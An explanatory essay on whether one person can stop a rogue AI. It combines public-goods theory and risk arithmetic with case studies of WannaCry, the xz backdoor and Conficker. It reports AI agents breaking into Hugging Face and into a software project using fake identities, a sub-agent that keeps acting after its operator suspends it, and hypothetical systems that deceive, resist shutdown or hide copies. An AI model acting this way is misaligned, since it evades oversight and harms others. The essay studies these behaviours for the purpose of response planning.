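# Can one skilled person stop a dangerous AI, and is global coordination needed?

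## What a dangerous AI is, and what it means to stop one

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and outside the intentions of its developers and users. Whether one skilled engineer can stop it depends largely on where it runs, who has copies of it, and what stopping it has to achieve. Some people expect that a competent engineer could always shut such a system down. Others think governments need to agree on a response, since a system that one country switches off could start up again in another. Each view fits some systems but not others.

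### Models, weights and agents

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes from training rather than being written out by hand. In training, the developer feeds the model an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections inside it to improve its outputs. Those strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with a copy and good enough computers can run the model.

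Compute means the chips and processing time that AI needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running a finished copy takes far less compute. So only a few organisations can make a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time), but many more could run one if they got the weights. Some developers keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

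An agent is an AI system that takes actions in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. It can write and run programs, open accounts, move files and hand parts of its task to other agents.

By late 2026, AI agents can work on a large project for days. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an engineer at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has a login screen, network drivers and permanent file storage.

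AI models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long people need to finish them. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the length of task agents could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. These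 weaknesses are limited comfort, because the fastest gains have come in work that a computer can check automatically, and it is very easy to check whether a break-in succeeded.

### Rogue AI and loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, gave an early definition in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He called an autonomous AI system potentially rogue if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A definition without that threshold is more useful for asking who can stop such systems, because the evidence so far comes from much smaller cases. An agent that gets into another company's servers and does little damage is still acting outside its developers' intentions, and someone still has to remove it.

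Loss of control is harder to define. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), considers control lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it in nearly the same words, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces that definition. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter one, in which the system must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

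The choice of definition affects the answer to who can stop an AI. Under the stricter definition, a system that one engineer can halt in an afternoon was never out of control, so the definition nearly settles the question. The UN panel's definition leaves it open and is therefore better to work with. It also explains an apparent reversal by Bengio, who co-chairs the panel. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described loss of control scenarios as hypothetical. In September, the panel judged that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory that July, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and some experts still find the catastrophic scenarios implausible.

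For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no clear, common definition of loss of control that people could act on. RAND noted in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there are also no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without those thresholds, whoever is on duty has to decide whether a problem is a bug or a crisis.

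People can also give up control of an AI without a struggle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, and others in which they deliberately release a highly autonomous system. In such cases, the people who want the AI running would be the first obstacle to stopping it.

### Error, misuse and goals nobody gave

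An AI that errs works on its assigned task but does it badly, for example by acting on out-of-date information. Its operator wants it to stop, and it does nothing to prevent that.

When an AI is misused, the adversary is a person. A criminal who uses a model to run scams or attack computers will restart the program after someone shuts it down, so stopping misuse is as much a job for the police as for engineers.

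The third possibility is an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Researchers call this misalignment, and it can arise by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. This mistake is harmless in a simple game, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal might give false information, conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal.

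These categories overlap. Bengio considered both a person who builds a rogue AI on purpose and a company or army whose AI develops a harmful subgoal while pursuing an acceptable goal. To someone trying to stop the system, the cause matters less than whether the system resists. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on that difference. In an accidental loss of control, such as several automated systems driving one another into a spiral, breaking the link between them ends the trouble, and an automatic cut-out like the ones that halt stock markets may be enough. An adversarial system adapts to each measure, so responders need a series of stronger ones in reserve.

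### Four tasks

"Stopping" an AI covers four separate jobs, and success at one can leave the next untouched.

Most people think of stopping an AI as interrupting a running system. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an article from the news agency AFP, the computer security specialist Nicolas Papernot defined a kill switch as the ability to interrupt an agent's action. The operator can do this by denying the agent computing power. Hindustan Times reported that India's central bank has proposed that the firms it regulates be able to deactivate their models, including through a kill switch.

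Even this job can go wrong. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service, so the operator has no control over the shipments. People also have to detect the problem, decide, act and check the effect before the harm becomes irreversible.

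Containing the system means keeping it from reaching more machines, accounts or people. Gruetzemacher proposes targeting whatever the AI depends on, above all data centres, networks and electricity. A system that still exists counts as contained if it can no longer operate freely.

Responders have to remove every copy of the AI before lifting containment, or the original danger returns. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Responders would then have to establish that no copies remain, which is much harder than finding one.

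Interrupting a dangerous AI may take minutes, but preventing another from being built has no end date, because the training methods and the reasons for using them remain even after a perfect clean-up. The UN panel made a related point about the July incident: halting it gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. Bengio worries that if a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few people bent on mass killing would be enough to produce one.

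### Who could do the stopping

At the smallest scale, the one who stops an AI is an individual with no official role in the matter. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to win approval. A human maintainer of the project refused the code, as Eurasia Review recounts. The maintainer had to be alert and have control over what the project accepted. The refusal did not halt the agent, which was running on someone else's computers.

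An insider with authority can end the process itself, which the maintainer could not do. A company can withdraw a model from all its customers or, if it hosts other people's models, take down their files. A state can give orders to companies, and under Gruetzemacher's plan, governments would divide up national networks and impose emergency controls on compute. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response, so even a powerful state may not know at first whom to contact.

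Where one state is not enough, a group of a few states may be, if the relevant companies and data centres are on their territory. Requiring all states to take part is very demanding, and is necessary only where a single holdout could undo everyone else's work. A more modest reason to cooperate is to share information. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

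### Four cases

Four situations cover most of the ground:

1. A system on one operator's machines.
2. A system that many firms and services depend on.
3. A model whose weights are already public.
4. A system that spreads to machines its operator does not control.

The AI Security Institute's test is an example of the first. Its agents were acting on the live internet without permission, but they ran on the institute's computers. After staff detected unusual data transfers on July 28, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In a case like this, one person can be enough, but they need access to the machines more than exceptional skill.

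For the second case, suppose thousands of firms and some hospitals rely on a single company's model. The same technician could perhaps switch it off with the same command. But Papernot pointed out that all the legitimate functions that rely on the computing power would stop too, at a cost he called "enormous". No technician should make that decision alone, and a company might reasonably hesitate until it had consulted the government.

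DeepSeek's R1 model is an example of the third case. The Chinese company released its weights in January 2025. Hosting sites could take the files down, which would deter casual users, but neither they nor DeepSeek could delete the copies on private disks. Bengio and colleagues write that weights cannot be recalled once released. Nobody can switch off every copy of R1, although anyone running the model can switch off their own in seconds.

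In Papernot's example of the fourth case, somebody uses an AI to spread a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, "device by device by device". The devices would have different owners, often in different countries. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an AI entrenched across borders would require either coordinating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. A lone expert might find a flaw that lets them disable every copy at once, but such a flaw may not exist.

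Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, has proposed a simpler division into three levels, which NDTV summarises. At the first level, a centralised system is entirely under its operator's control, and an emergency shutdown is "theoretically and practically possible". At the other two, which are decentralised, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything is much harder. The first level corresponds to the system on one operator's machines. The decentralised levels include much of what makes a spreading system hard to stop, but they begin earlier, when people deliberately grant these permissions.

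The division sorts systems by how far their actions reach. It is less useful for the model that hospitals rely on, which may be fully centralised but impossible to switch off without unacceptable harm. It also fits public weights badly, because every downloaded copy of R1 can be a centralised system with an owner and a working off switch, but the owners have no reason to shut down their copies on the same day.

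## When one effort is enough and when everyone must take part

If a model like R1 turned out to be dangerous, each owner could switch off their copy in seconds, but the danger would remain until every owner had done so. Economists have studied problems like this for decades in the theory of public goods. A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay for it. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of stargazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If somebody reduces the glare from artificial light, everyone nearby can see meteors better, including those who did nothing to help.

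Whoever stops a dangerous AI protects everyone it would have harmed, so there is a temptation to free-ride, leaving the work and the cost to others. Within a country, the government can overcome this by collecting taxes and passing laws. There is no world government to tax states or make laws for them, so they have to contribute voluntarily.

### Best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort

How bad the free-riding gets depends on how separate contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983. Write x₁, x₂, ..., x_N for what each of N actors contributes, and Q for the amount of the good that everyone ends up with:

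- Best effort: Q = max(x₁, ..., x_N). Only the largest contribution counts.
- Weakest link: Q = min(x₁, ..., x_N). Only the smallest contribution counts.
- Aggregate effort: Q = x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_N. Every contribution counts equally.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these formulas to computer security and illustrates them with city walls. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. If it has a single wall of uneven height, attackers will climb over the lowest part. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, every hour of labour helps.

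In Varian's model, everyone benefits if the system works, and each person bears the cost of their own effort. People add effort as long as the improved chance of success is worth more to them than the added cost. In the best-effort case, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by working harder than the least motivated person, so that person sets the level of effort for the whole group. When people's costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of effort is very high, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows.

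If everyone in a weakest-link group expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is the sensible choice. Varian shows that this problem goes away if people act in turn and can see what the others have done. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory evidence that supports this. Subjects who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts under all three formulas, while those who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal result.

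### Asteroids, smallpox and the ozone layer

Barrett used the same distinctions to explain why states supply some global public goods and fail to supply others. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, he imagines people learning that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, and a single country would gain enough from it to justify paying the full cost.

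A best-effort good can need international cooperation simply because it is expensive. If the project costs less than the benefit to the country that gains most, that country has a reason to act alone. If it costs more than that but less than the combined benefit to all countries, the project is still worth doing, but no country will do it alone. The countries then have to share the cost, as they did for the particle physics laboratory CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER.

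In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) adds that leaders would rather push the cost onto another country that could afford it. This would probably not be fatal if an asteroid were on its way, but it could waste years if the danger were slower and experts disagreed about it.

Smallpox is Barrett's example of a weakest link. As long as the disease survived anywhere, every country had to guard against it, even those that had eliminated it at home. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett notes that if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still exist. Eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control would have, and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. It still nearly failed, partly because voluntary contributions from other countries were, in Barrett's word, "miserly",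 as can happen when each country hopes another will pay.

Limiting climate change depends on aggregate effort, because total emissions matter. A country as small as Monaco makes little difference, and no single country can solve the problem alone.

Barrett has two further categories, coordination and mutual restraint, which concern what the parties want rather than how their contributions combine. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others are doing. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already drove on that side, and nobody had to force it. A good requires mutual restraint if it lasts only while every capable actor refrains from something that each may be tempted to do. Barrett's example is the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All countries are better off with a complete ban, but each might prefer that the others stop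 using the chemicals while it continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each pursues their own interest.

Countries can therefore face very different incentives under the same formula. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one usually has a strong reason to follow, because it can then stop vaccinating. If it still prefers not to, eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to pay or threaten the holdout. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did both. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated developing countries for the cost of complying. Fairly cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals also helped, as Anomaly points out.

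### Collective action on AI

de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, brought this kind of theory to the scattered literature on AI. They define collective action as the actions of two or more individuals or agents that combine to achieve a result. In his summary of the paper, de Neufville gives three purposes for which AI needs it: agreeing on rules and standards, making AI broadly beneficial rather than merely profitable, and avoiding competition or conflict that makes AI unsafe.

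De Neufville and Baum distinguish cases where individual and collective interests mostly agree, such as building a common AI platform, from cases where those interests diverge. Their main example of divergence is a race in which each developer wants to be first, though everyone would be better off if all took more care. Races are not always harmful, since they can also bring useful AI sooner. A problem's difficulty also depends on whether solving it takes one actor or many. Government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities can each help, but de Neufville and Baum do not think any of them can handle every case.

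In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the three formulas more directly. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate-effort problem, basic safeguards wherever anyone develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link problem, and technical breakthroughs as a best-effort problem. They also explain that misclassifying a problem wastes time, either on negotiating a treaty over something one company could do or on pressing individual firms to do what only states can achieve together.

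### Sorting the tasks

Shutting down one running system is a best-effort good, meaning that one success is enough. If ten people try to halt an agent and one succeeds, it doesn't matter that the other nine failed. In the AI Security Institute's runaway test, for example, the institute's own staff ended the run. A system that copies itself is harder to stop, because one surviving copy can replace all the others. Unless a single flaw disables every copy, success depends on whoever is least careful about removing theirs, just as eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did the least to control it.

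Discovering a safety method resembles discovering a vaccine. Researchers in the United States developed both polio vaccines with private American money, and the whole world now uses them. Blomquist and colleagues' example of a discovery that could spread this way is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such research may still cost too much for one laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international safety project modelled on CERN and ITER, with its own computing power and engineers, and access to leading developers' models.

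This classification is doubtful because a safety method may also make AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for understanding a model could improve oversight but also help people build more powerful models. A vaccine, by contrast, does not help its users make a stronger virus. A state or company that discovers such a tool might have good reasons to keep it secret, and then the best effort would benefit only whoever made it.

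Getting every developer to adopt the method is a weakest-link problem, at least if one unsafe system could harm everyone. Nine careful developers do not make up for a tenth who skips the precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an incentive to skip them, since each developer benefits from the others' spending on safety and would rather let them pay for it. Adoption also has to last. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended after a change of administration.

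Some safety methods don't need enforcement. If a method also makes models more reliable, customers will ask for it and developers will adopt it to keep up. Barrett suggests that clean technologies may similarly spread without enforcement once enough countries use them. Adoption is then more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, since each party does best by matching the others. Developers are less likely to adopt methods that make a model slower, more expensive or less capable. When an unsafe model does only a little harm, such as adding slightly to the total amount of fraud, every developer who adopts the method reduces the total, so adoption is an aggregate effort.

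Protecting the world's software against known security flaws combines all three formulas. One good programmer can write a patch, or correction, for everyone. Installing it is mostly an aggregate effort, since each patched machine leaves attackers one fewer target. Within a single organisation, however, security may depend on the weakest link. A hospital that has patched 999 of its 1,000 computers could still lose its records if an intruder gets in through the last one and can move freely through the network.

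Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for cases that fall between aggregate effort and weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight and add them up:

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_Nx_N

This is aggregate effort if every weight is 1, and weakest link if w₁ is 1 and the others are 0. Patching is probably somewhere in between, with extra weight on the worst-defended machines. The hospital can greatly reduce that extra weight by dividing its network so that an intruder on one computer cannot reach the others.

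Ensuring that nobody builds a catastrophic system requires mutual restraint, meaning that every actor able to build one must refrain, and keep refraining, even though some expect to profit from going ahead. The comparison with smallpox is discouraging because the last country to eliminate the disease got to stop vaccinating, whereas the last developer to hold back gives up a chance to be ahead. Threats may help, but Barrett points out that a threat works only if those who make it would be better off carrying it out, and this becomes harder to arrange as the number of countries grows.

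Restraint by everyone may be unnecessary, for three reasons. First, a few companies and states might control the chips that any such project needs, so their agreement could be enough. Second, one actor might use advanced AI to prevent everyone else from building a catastrophic system. Success would then depend on the single best effort again, but there would be a risk of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for somebody to take a drastic step too readily when many could each take it alone. Third, defences might improve until a system that would once have been catastrophic was only a nuisance.

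An agreement not to release dangerous systems may also be insufficient. A developer who believes that a dangerous system is safe will release it without thinking that this breaks the agreement. So the parties also need a way to tell which systems are dangerous.

### What happens when the chances add up

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a catastrophic system. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of doing so per year, a figure invented for illustration. If the developers' chances are independent, the chance that none of N developers releases such a system in a given year is 0.98^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^N. For any yearly chance p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

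| Number of developers | Chance of at least one catastrophic release in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

The total risk grows with time just as it grows with the number of developers. Five developers over ten years have as many chances to go wrong as fifty developers in one year, so their total risk is also 64%. Keeping the group small makes the risk grow more slowly but does not stop it from growing.

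Some developers may be less careful than others. Suppose 49 developers each carry a yearly risk of 0.1% and a fiftieth carries a risk of 20%. The total risk is about 24%. Eliminating the risk from the 49 careful developers would lower the total only to 20%, while making the fiftieth as careful as the rest would lower it to about 5%. This weakest-link example suggests that a safety campaign should start with the least careful developer, who may also be the least willing to listen.

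Defence has the same problem. A defence that stops 99% of incidents has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of stopping all of 100 independent incidents. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it could fail only about once in a thousand times. The chance of stopping every incident is critical when a single failure would be a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. It hardly matters for ordinary break-ins, because organisations can recover from the occasional one.

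The formula can also work in the defenders' favour when one success is enough. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of stopping an incident, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

All these results assume that developers fail independently, which is probably false because they copy one another's methods. If each of the fifty developers has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one catastrophic release could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how their failures are related. If all fifty used the same flawed technique and always failed together, the chance would be 2% rather than 64%, but a failure would mean fifty catastrophic releases. If no two developers ever failed in the same year, the fifty chances would add up to 100%.

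The 2% would not stay fixed either. More competitors could lead to more rushing, which would raise everyone's chance of a mistake. A frightening near miss could make everyone more careful and lower that chance.

For defence, the assumption of independence can mislead in either direction. If all 100 incidents involve copies of one model using the same trick, a defence may stop all of them or none, depending on whether it recognises the trick. An adversary that learns from its failures will search for the one weakness in a hundred instead of finding it by chance. Ten defenders who rely on the same detection software may be little better than one.

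Even so, stopping one incident differs from preventing all of them, whatever the exact numbers are. Stopping one may be a best-effort good, which a single skilled person with access to the system can supply for everyone. But stopping an incident at one developer leaves the others as likely to fail as before, so preventing all incidents may not be a best-effort good. One person might discover a method that reduces the 2% risk to almost nothing, but only at the companies that used it.

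## Computer attacks that one person stopped, and one that took a coalition

Good first-hand accounts exist of how people fought three computer attacks. In two of them, one person took the decisive step. Marcus Hutchins halted the WannaCry worm in 2017, and Andres Freund exposed a backdoor in the Linux software package xz in 2024. The third attack, the Conficker worm, appeared in 2008, and hundreds of people fought it for more than a year without ever getting rid of it. People wrote the malicious code in all three cases, and none involved a rogue AI. But the defenders had to deal with code on machines they did not own, in many countries, as they would with a spreading AI.

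### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it could spread without anybody opening an attachment. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, using attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by 12 May, when the worm began to spread.

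In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, was supposed to be on holiday. He came home from lunch at about 2.30 pm, got a sample of the worm from a fellow researcher and ran it on a test system. The worm tried to contact a domain name, or web address, that nobody owned. Hutchins registered the name, which cost him about ten dollars according to Domain Incite. He told the story the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), on the blog he wrote as MalwareTech.

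This was routine work. Criminals often control infected computers through a domain, and a defender who gets hold of that domain can count the infected machines and sometimes interfere with the infections. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. He pointed this one at a sinkhole, a server that collects traffic from infected machines, and expected to learn how far the worm had spread.

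In fact he had stopped it. When a copy of WannaCry started up, it first tried to connect to that domain. It shut itself down if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and looked for other computers to infect. Hutchins believes this was a botched attempt to avoid being studied. Researchers run suspicious programs in sealed-off test systems called sandboxes, some of which answer requests for any web address, even one that does not exist. A reply from a nonexistent domain would reveal a sandbox, and the worm would quit. Once the domain existed, every copy that could reach it got a reply and shut down. Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* also considers this explanation more likely than a deliberate off switch, though only the attackers know for certain.

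Hutchins did not learn any of this for more than three hours. At about 6.30 pm, a colleague who had looked at the code told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. A researcher at another company had just posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm twice, once with the domain reachable and once with the connection blocked. It encrypted his test files only when the connection failed, so his colleague was wrong. But when Hutchins registered the domain, he could not have ruled out that doing so would trigger the encryption. A real drawback of acting alone and quickly is that nobody has checked whether the action will help.

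By then the worm had been spreading for hours. Hutchins's post dates the first traffic to about 9 am British time, and *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), by the chief executive of Hutchins's employer, puts the registration at about 3 pm. The National Audit Office reports more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries in total. Neino told the US Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million before the registration. A few weeks earlier, Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) had estimated that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand in that period, so the larger figure deserves some caution. Registering the domain did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted.

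Other people then had to keep the domain online, because the worm would have started up again if the connection failed. Attackers flooded the domain with junk traffic from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. French police seized two of the researchers' servers, believing they were spreading the worm, according to TechCrunch's *What CISOs need to learn from WannaCry*. The exhausted researchers later moved the domain to Cloudflare, a company with far more capacity. Kryptos Logic also suspected that some network operators had blocked the domain, presumably thinking it malicious, which would have exposed the computers they meant to protect.

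Within days, somebody was circulating altered copies of WannaCry that checked for different domains. Check Point Research reported in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had registered one of these domains on 15 May. The altered copies hardly spread, because researchers registered the new domains at once and many organisations had begun to protect themselves. As Hutchins warned in his post, anyone could have removed the check altogether, and registering a domain would then not have stopped the attack.

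The lasting remedy was the patch, which Microsoft now also released for versions of Windows it no longer supported. Installing it took a long time. A month later, Neino reported that his company's servers had blocked over 60 million attempted infections, including about 275,000 in two days at one American hospital.

At the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), US official Tom Bossert blamed North Korea for the worm and said of Hutchins, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky." Kryptos Logic objects to calling Hutchins an accidental hero, since looking for such domains was his job. Both seem right, because finding the domain took skill and practice, but it was luck that owning it stopped the worm.

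### The xz backdoor

Many Linux systems use xz to compress files. In March 2024, a software developer named Freund discovered that it contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. He described the discovery on oss-security, a public mailing list, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), and noted that he was not a security researcher.

Over several weeks, he had noticed something odd on computers running a development version of Debian, a distribution (packaged version) of Linux. Logins through SSH, the standard program for controlling a server remotely, were using too much processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also producing unexplained warnings.

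Freund traced the delay to a part of xz that SSH loads indirectly on Debian and several other distributions. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the malicious code came from the xz project itself. Most of it was in files disguised as test data. A step needed to activate it was present only in the release packages, so anyone reading the project's public source code would not have seen that step. The backdoor interfered with how SSH checks a user's key, and Freund thought it probably let an attacker log in or run commands without permission.

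The code was fairly close to wide release. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two infected versions of xz to late February and 9 March, and Freund published his message on 29 March. By then, few distributions had adopted either version, and mostly in pre-release editions. Linux Compatible lists updates from Debian's testing edition, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and two early editions of Fedora. The code would next have reached the stable editions that cautious organisations run on their servers.

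Freund could remove the backdoor only from his own machines. He alerted Debian's security team and then a mailing list for distributors, but not the xz project, because one of its developers appeared to be responsible. Another developer isolated the malicious code, and a third wrote a script to detect vulnerable systems. One distributor informed the US government's cybersecurity agency. The distributors issued updates, and by the next day GitHub, which hosted the project, had disabled its page (Patrakov, 2024). The cleanup was much easier than after WannaCry, because few machines had the bad versions and a distributor can send one update to all its users.

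The attacker had also been careless. The delay came from a slow search through the computer's memory, which a better programmer might have avoided. The second infected version already included changes meant to stop the memory warnings. A third might have fixed the delay too, leaving Freund little reason to look.

### Conficker

Conficker also spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, about four weeks earlier. It added each infected computer to a botnet, a network of machines that one party controls remotely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

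Earlier botnets received instructions from a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had learned to block. A computer infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list and had to register only one of the names to send instructions. The defenders worked out the formula too, but they had to block all 250 names every day, because the author could use any name they missed.

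Hutchins's method would not have stopped Conficker, because connecting to a domain did not make the worm quit. The worm also accepted only instructions cryptographically signed by its author. A defender who registered a domain could keep the author from using it for a day and count the computers that connected to it.

One small company, Support Intelligence, tried to do this anyway, registering 500 names a day at its own expense. In late January 2009 it asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, for help with the cost. Within a week, ICANN, Microsoft, security researchers and several registries, which manage the names under endings such as .com, were meeting in Atlanta to organise what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees. Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, wrote in *Conficker Summary and Review* that the company's effort had put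 an "unreasonable and precarious burden on a single individual".

The first version of Conficker used five endings, all managed by three companies. The second version added three more, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the names. Late in February the author released a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under at least 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. In about three months, the minimal coalition, meaning the smallest group whose joint action would be enough, had grown from three companies to the registries of over 100 countries. It grew only because the author had rewritten the program to make the defenders' work harder.

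ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with so many registries, and some of its contact details were out of date. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. A few said blocking would break local rules. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked the whole list.

Blocking every name day after day was harder. Suppose the group had a 99.99% chance of blocking any given name, a figure invented for illustration, and that its mistakes were independent. It would block all of 250 names on about 97.5% of days (0.9999^250), but all of 50,000 on fewer than 1% of days (0.9999^50,000). The longer list also had a drawback for the author, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would reach only about 1% of the machines that day.

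In March, the group missed two or three domains (the review gives both numbers), and the author used them to upgrade more machines to the new version, which eventually ran on about a million. That version could also pass updates directly between infected computers. In April, the author used this method to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, which no registry could have prevented because the method didn't use domains.

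Nearly everyone interviewed for The Rendon Group's review thought the Working Group had kept the author from using the botnet for a major attack. But the interviewees were judging their own work, and according to the review, the author did not seem to have tried very hard. Several interviewees believed a determined author would have found a way through.

They judged the cleanup of infected computers much more harshly, and one of them said the group had "barely even touched" it. At least five million machines still carried the worm when the review was written, so the registries had to keep blocking domain names indefinitely. Many of the defenders were volunteers with other jobs, and burnout became a serious problem. Nobody had identified the worm's author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

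Companies, researchers and registries formed this global coalition in a few weeks, largely through people who already knew one another. It was not an agreement among governments, and one member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

### What made one person enough

Hutchins and Freund shared four advantages: a fixed weak point, access to it, an adversary who did not adapt in time, and many other people who did the follow-up work.

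Hutchins could stop WannaCry because it checked a single domain that never changed. He asked a colleague to confirm this on the day, because he knew that some worms switch domains. If it had used a new list of domains each day, he would have been in much the same position as Support Intelligence. If it had had no domain check, he would have had nothing to register, and the defence would have depended on patching. The weak point of the backdoor Freund found was the delay it caused. Without that delay and the memory warnings, the backdoor would probably have reached the stable editions of Linux before anyone found it, if anyone did.

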